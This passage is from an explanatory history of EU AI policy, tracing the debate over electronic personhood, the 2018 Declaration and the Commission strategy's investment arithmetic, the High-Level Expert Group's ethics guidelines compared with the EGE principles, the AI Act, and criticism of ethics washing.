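Delvaux answered the letter on 13 April 2018. According to Hansens, in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she said that the critics had read only part of her report, which asked for a study and did not call for a new legal status. She was right that it asked for a study, since the letter quotes option (f) as a recommendation and omits the opening words of paragraph 59, in which the Parliament asked the Commission to explore the option. She added that she preferred to hold liable the person best placed to prevent the risk, although her 2016 draft had made strict liability the rule. She told Delcker that she had mainly wanted to start a public debate, and that "maybe at the end of the day" the idea would turn out to be bad.

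She made a modest case for studying the idea. In *Rise of the #robots*, a January 2017 interview with EU Reporter, she described a limited "e-personality" for compensation, similar to that of companies and "not for tomorrow". She named two proponents in Leaders League, Andrea Bertolini of the Sant'Anna School in Pisa and the Paris lawyer Alain Bensoussan. Under their proposal, as she explained it, the e-personality would be used to raise a fund for victims when nobody else could be held liable because of a robot's autonomy.

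In Maastricht University's *Should robots be given legal personhood?*, lawyers explained to a public audience that legal personality is the ability to hold rights and obligations, and that a legislator can confer it on anybody or anything. Some of the non-lawyers became more open to legal personality for robots once they understood that it did not mean treating robots as humans, but they still wanted to know which problems it would solve.

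Electronic personhood would give the victim a single defendant. If a robot burned down a neighbour's house, the neighbour could look up its registration number, claim against its fund, and leave the manufacturer, programmer and owner to argue about who should bear the cost. If the owner sold the robot, the fund would go with it.

However, victims would get most of the same benefits from being able to claim directly against an insurer, and motor insurance in the EU already works this way without making the car a legal person. The German law professor Gerhard Wagner, in *Robot, Inc.* (2019), also analysed robot personality as a way to separate assets and limit liability, and concluded that it would need to be backed by minimum capital or compulsory insurance. Once the law requires either, the personality itself adds little for accident victims. It might be more useful for contracts, where a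 machine that buys and sells could be a party in its own name. The Parliament hinted at this in option (f), which mentions robots that "interact with third parties independently", but did not develop the point.

### The later rejections and the current debate

The Commission's advisers rejected the idea twice in 2019. In June its High-Level Expert Group on AI, in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (2019), urged policymakers not to establish legal personality for AI systems or robots. It argued that legal personality was inconsistent with human agency and responsibility and that it created a moral hazard. The first argument resembles the EGE's, and the second was the EESC's. The overlap is unsurprising, since the group included Catelijne Muller, who had drafted the EESC's opinion, and Raja Chatila, who had signed the open letter.

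The separate expert group on liability reached the same conclusion that November on more practical grounds. It found that the harm caused by even fully autonomous technologies can generally be traced to risks for which existing persons or companies can be held responsible. Electronic persons would need assets of their own, which would in effect cap what victims could recover. Claimants would then try to get around the cap by suing the people behind the robot, as they sometimes do with companies. The neighbour's half a million euros in the invented accident illustrates this problem.

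The Parliament dropped the idea on 20 October 2020, when it adopted a new request for liability rules by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. It reasoned that legal personality was unnecessary because damage by an AI system nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with the system. The Parliament had not endorsed personhood in 2017, but it had asked for a study of the idea, and in 2020 it no longer did.

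Electronic personhood is still debated outside the EU institutions. Baeyaert, an independent researcher on AI governance, examines the EU's retreat from the idea and argues for keeping legal frameworks centred on humans. Joel Leibo and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). They describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can grant separately to solve particular problems, without first deciding whether an AI is conscious. For example, they suggest using it to give people who contract with an AI agent an identifiable party that can face sanctions. This is close to Delvaux's limited e-personality and has the same weakness, since a fine has little effect on an agent that has nothing to lose.

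## The April 2018 Declaration and the Commission's AI strategy

The Commission had already begun separate work on AI ethics when the open letter against electronic persons appeared. On 9 March 2018, the day the EGE issued its statement, the Commission invited applications for an expert group on AI. The group would advise on building a broad "European AI Alliance" of interested parties, help carry out the AI strategy due in April, and draft ethics guidelines by the end of the year. The Commission promised that the guidelines would follow a wide consultation and build on the EGE statement. Applications closed on 9 April.

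This was more than the EGE could count on, since the Commission had no duty to respond. TU Delft, the rapporteur's university, called the statement the cornerstone of the coming guidelines. But the published statement cannot have prompted the Commission to want guidelines, because planning an expert group, its tasks and its deadline takes longer than a morning. An earlier draft might have, as Commission staff had helped to prepare the text. The EGE had also asked for a broad public debate about values, whereas the Commission started with experts and a deadline, and left the public to comment on what the experts wrote.

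### The Declaration of 10 April

Ministers and officials from 24 Member States and Norway signed the Declaration in Brussels at the EU's annual Digital Day. Romania, Greece and Cyprus joined in May and Croatia in July, according to the European Commission's *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Agence Europe reported in *Declaration by EU28 and Norway to boost artificial intelligence* that a Commission official attributed the absence of the first three to procedure, not opposition.

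The text, *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, is short. The governments agreed to cooperate in three areas:

- Europe's technological and industrial capacity in AI and the uptake of AI, including better access to public data.
- Social and economic challenges, such as changing labour markets and the need for retraining.
- An adequate legal and ethical framework, built on EU fundamental rights and values and on principles such as transparency and accountability.

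Fourteen measures follow, most of which commit a government to very little. The signatories agreed to "consider" making AI a priority in research funding, to "exchange views" on ethical and legal frameworks, and to "contribute to efforts" to open up public data. A government could do all of this without changing a law, and the Declaration contains no sum of money. One measure is worded more strongly, with the signatories agreeing to "ensure" that people stay at the centre when AI is developed, used and involved in decisions, and to prevent harmful uses. This is similar to the EGE's meaningful human control, but the signatories did not define harm or explain what being at the centre requires.

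The governments referred to the European Council's request of October 2017 and to the Commission's forthcoming strategy, but not to the EGE or the Parliament. The three areas probably came from the Commission. Mariya Gabriel, the digital commissioner, told the press that the day had confirmed the three areas "upon which we are currently concentrating". The Declaration also supports the AI Alliance, which the Commission had announced a month earlier. The Declaration is better evidence that governments accepted the Commission's plan than that they shaped it.

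Few people noticed the signing, because Mark Zuckerberg testified before the US Senate the same day. In *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence the European Way*, Djeffal (2018) thought the Declaration might matter more than the testimony in the long run. Other governments talked about AI as a race, and he cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in the field "will rule the world". Djeffal instead compared the Declaration to the European Coal and Steel Community, the 1950s forerunner of the EU. He wrote that data are an input to AI as coal is to steel, and that both AI and steel can serve peaceful or military ends. He also drew on the theory that integration in one policy area spills over into the next, so that joint research might eventually lead to convergent rules on ethics and law.

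The comparison makes the Declaration look better than it was. As Djeffal noted, the Coal and Steel Community had a supranational authority with its own powers, and the governments of 2018 created nothing like it. They had not given up on the race either, since one of their stated purposes was to increase the EU's "competitiveness, attractiveness and excellence" in AI research. Djeffal was right that a promise to exchange views left each country some leeway on ethics and law.

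### How EUR 20 billion was supposed to add up

The strategy of 25 April had nearly the same three aims as the Declaration: more industrial capacity and uptake, preparation for social and economic change, and an appropriate ethical and legal framework. The European Commission put much of its effort into the first. It cited McKinsey estimates of private investment in AI in 2016, which were EUR 2.4–3.2 billion for Europe, EUR 6.5–9.7 billion for Asia and EUR 12.1–18.6 billion for North America. It then set an EU target for public and private investment of at least EUR 20 billion in total by the end of 2020, and more than EUR 20 billion a year over the following decade.

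The calculation started from an estimate that public bodies and companies in the EU had spent EUR 4–5 billion on AI research and development in 2017. Spending at that rate would have totalled EUR 12–15 billion over the next three years. The Commission planned to increase its own spending by about 70%, to EUR 1.5 billion for 2018–2020, through Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme. It expected this money to trigger another EUR 2.5 billion through existing partnerships with industry, such as those in robotics and big data. If Member States and the rest of the private sector made "similar investment efforts", the total would grow to around EUR 7 billion a year, or slightly more than EUR 20 billion over three years.

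The Commission controlled only EUR 1.5 billion, less than a tenth of the target. Even with the industry partnerships, about EUR 16 billion had to come from companies and from governments that had just agreed to "consider" the matter. The baseline was also a rough estimate, which makes the target hard to check afterwards. The Commission calculated that about 13% of its own research budget for information technology went to AI, and assumed a similar share for governments and businesses. It noted that the result was consistent with McKinsey's findings.

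To address social and economic change, the Commission promised retraining schemes for workers whose jobs were at risk and support for digital traineeships. It did not take up the basic income or the robot tax that had divided the Parliament, though it conceded in a footnote that automation may affect how countries finance social protection.

### What the strategy took from the EGE and the Parliament

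The EGE appears in the strategy almost entirely as a contributor to the future guidelines. A footnote to the third aim describes the guidelines as "building on the work" of the group, and under the list of actions, stakeholders and experts will develop the draft guidelines "in cooperation with" it. In the chapter on ethics, the Commission wrote that the guidelines "will build on" the EGE's work and "take inspiration from other similar efforts". The EGE's statement is mentioned only in the footnote on those other efforts, alongside the Asilomar principles, the Montréal draft and ten principles from the trade union federation UNI Global Union.

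The EGE's ideas had much less effect on the strategy's content. The Commission did not list the nine principles or indicate which of them it accepted. It defined AI as systems that act "with some degree of autonomy", the usage the EGE had called a misnomer seven weeks earlier. It wrote that people should know whether they are communicating with a machine or a human, as the EGE had urged under its principle of human dignity. But the Parliament had already asked for recognisable robots in 2017, so the Commission may not have got the idea from the EGE.

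The planned AI Alliance came closest to the public deliberation the EGE wanted. It was open to a wide range of groups, including trade unions and consumer organisations, and had more than 2,700 members by April 2019. The Commission also expected it to encourage private investment, which is an odd task for a forum on the values a society wants in its technology.

The strategy mentions the Parliament's resolution in one sentence, alongside the EESC's opinion. In it, the Commission noted the Parliament's "wide-ranging recommendations on civil law rules on robotics" without discussing any of them. This is less dismissive than it looks, because the Commission had already replied formally to the Parliament in May 2017 and dealt with liability in the accompanying staff paper. The strategy does not mention electronic personhood. Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence*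 reports that the industry commissioner, Elżbieta Bieńkowska, rejected the idea at the press conference, saying robots would never be treated as humans. The consumer organisation BEUC still wanted more concrete action on liability and safety.

### From nine principles to four principles and seven requirements

The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence on 14 June 2018, with 52 members from academia, civil society and industry, according to Bristows' *Developments in AI regulation* (2018). Six months later the group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), which contained five principles and ten requirements. The principles were to do good, do no harm, respect human autonomy, be just and be explicable. Explicable means roughly that people can understand how a system works and why it produces its results.

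The first four are the standard principles of medical ethics. Boldt and Orrù (2022), in *Towards a unified list of ethical principles for emerging technologies*, credit the fifth to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, a member of the expert group, and his colleagues. The framework therefore came from bioethics through Floridi's team. Its link to the EGE was indirect, since Floridi's team had arrived at its five principles by comparing six earlier lists, including the EGE's.

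The draft drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). In the final version of 8 April 2019, the group dropped the principle of doing good. The remaining four are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, and from these the group derived seven requirements for AI systems. Most of the EGE's themes have a counterpart somewhere in this scheme:

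| EGE principle (2018) | Closest match in the 2019 guidelines | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | A foundation of the whole text | No longer a separate principle; telling people they face a machine moves to transparency |
| Autonomy | Respect for human autonomy; human agency and oversight | Kept; transparency becomes a separate requirement |
| Responsibility | Partly accountability and societal well-being | No longer a separate principle; democratic deliberation does not decide what counts as good |
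| Justice, equity and solidarity | Fairness; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | More about bias and access, less about sharing wealth globally |
| Democracy | Part of societal and environmental well-being | Care in electoral uses replaces public debate on regulation |
| Rule of law and accountability | Accountability; lawfulness as a general condition | Audits and redress kept; who is liable left to other experts |
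| Security, safety, bodily and mental integrity | Prevention of harm; technical robustness and safety | Kept, with more technical detail |
| Data protection and privacy | Privacy and data governance | Data quality added; no requirement for the suggested right to meaningful human contact |
| Sustainability | Societal and environmental well-being | Merged with social effects; encouraged, no longer a priority |

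The expert group acknowledged the EGE's nine principles in the final guidelines and wrote that it was building further on them. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gave the EGE more credit, describing the guidelines as building "in particular" on the work of the EGE and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. The table is better evidence that the guidelines share themes with the EGE's principles than that they derive directly from them, because dignity, privacy and non-discrimination are all in the EU Charter, which both groups used as a source. The EGE had also started from dignity in an earlier opinion on synthetic biology, which Boldt and Orrù compare with the guidelines.

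The statement and the guidelines differ most in whom they address. Much of what the EGE asked for, such as clarifying liability and holding public debates, was work for governments and legislators. The expert group wrote mainly for people who develop or use AI systems, and gave them a list of questions for checking their own work. After a trial with companies and other organisations, it published the final checklist in July 2020. The checklist made the guidelines more usable than the statement. It also narrowed them, because a software company can test its data for bias but cannot organise a democratic debate about automation.

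The expert group was also more flexible about human control. The EGE had wanted humans to remain ultimately in control. As the European Commission summarised it, the group's oversight requirement allows different degrees of control, with more testing and stricter governance where humans have less. This is easier to apply to a system that makes thousands of decisions a second, but it implies that testing can partly replace human control. The group also addressed conflicts between principles, which the EGE had not. It accepted that trade-offs are often unavoidable and asked developers to account for them.

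### The coordinated plan and the AI Act

Member States, Norway, Switzerland and the Commission met between June and November 2018 to turn the promised cooperation into a plan. The European Commission published the resulting *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) on 7 December. Only five Member States had a national AI strategy at the time, and the Commission encouraged all of them to have one by mid-2019. It also proposed that the EU spend at least EUR 1 billion a year on AI from 2021. The Commission reused the figure of EUR 7 billion a year with a different meaning. In April the figure had meant the total public and private investment needed by 2020, but in December it meant the public share of the later target of EUR 20 billion a year.

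The details are in an annex, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Its wording is not much stronger than the Declaration's, and many of the measures for governments begin with "Member States are encouraged". The section on ethics relies on the expert group's guidelines, and a footnote links to the EGE's statement as work the group was building on. The main addition is "ethics by design", which means that developers should build ethical principles into a product from the start. The Commission promised to include this in its calls for AI research proposals, which gave the idea some force because applicants for EU money have to take such conditions seriously.

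The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, introduced binding rules. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Act bans certain practices, including some forms of social scoring, which the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) had compared to a caste system. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and providers must generally ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Recital 27 describes the seven requirements as non-binding principles and attributes them to the High-Level Expert Group, without mentioning the EGE. The first bans have applied since February 2025. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already subject to EU safety law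 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Did ethics serve the market or delay the law?

Troels Krarup and Maja Horst, in *European artificial intelligence policy as digital single market making* (2023), interpret the EU's AI policy, including its ethics, as part of building a single market. The Commission's own language supports this interpretation. In 2019 it called ethical AI "a win-win proposition" that would help European companies by "establishing a brand", and the expert group's draft had used the same commercial language. The EGE took a similar view, wanting people to see ethics as a stimulus to innovation rather than a barrier.

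Principles adopted for commercial reasons can still be right, and safety rules often help honest producers. But the commercial motive becomes a problem when a principle costs European companies money without bringing them extra customers. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group, gave an example when the guidelines came out. He wrote that the group had originally drawn "red lines" against uses such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens, but that pressure from industry reduced these to "critical concerns". He called the outcome "ethics washing", though he still thought the guidelines were the best available basis for further discussion.

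Ben Wagner, in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), argued more broadly that ethics was becoming the easy option for companies and governments that did not want binding rules. The Commission had already answered this in its strategy, where it presented guidelines as "a first step" and self-regulation as "a first set of benchmarks", and said it would review the law if necessary. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence likewise wrote in its draft guidelines that they were neither a substitute for regulation nor meant to deter it.

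The EU did eventually pass an AI law, so the focus on ethics did not prevent regulation permanently. Whether it delayed regulation is harder to establish, because the Commission had no draft AI law in 2018 that the guidelines could have held up. The decisive push came from a new Commission President, Ursula von der Leyen, who promised in July 2019 to propose legislation within her first 100 days but did not do so until April 2021. The expert group recommended banning mass scoring of individuals in June 2019, two months after the guidelines that had disappointed Metzinger, and the Act's narrower ban on social scoring took effect almost six years later. The Act does not cover military AI, the subject of his other red line.
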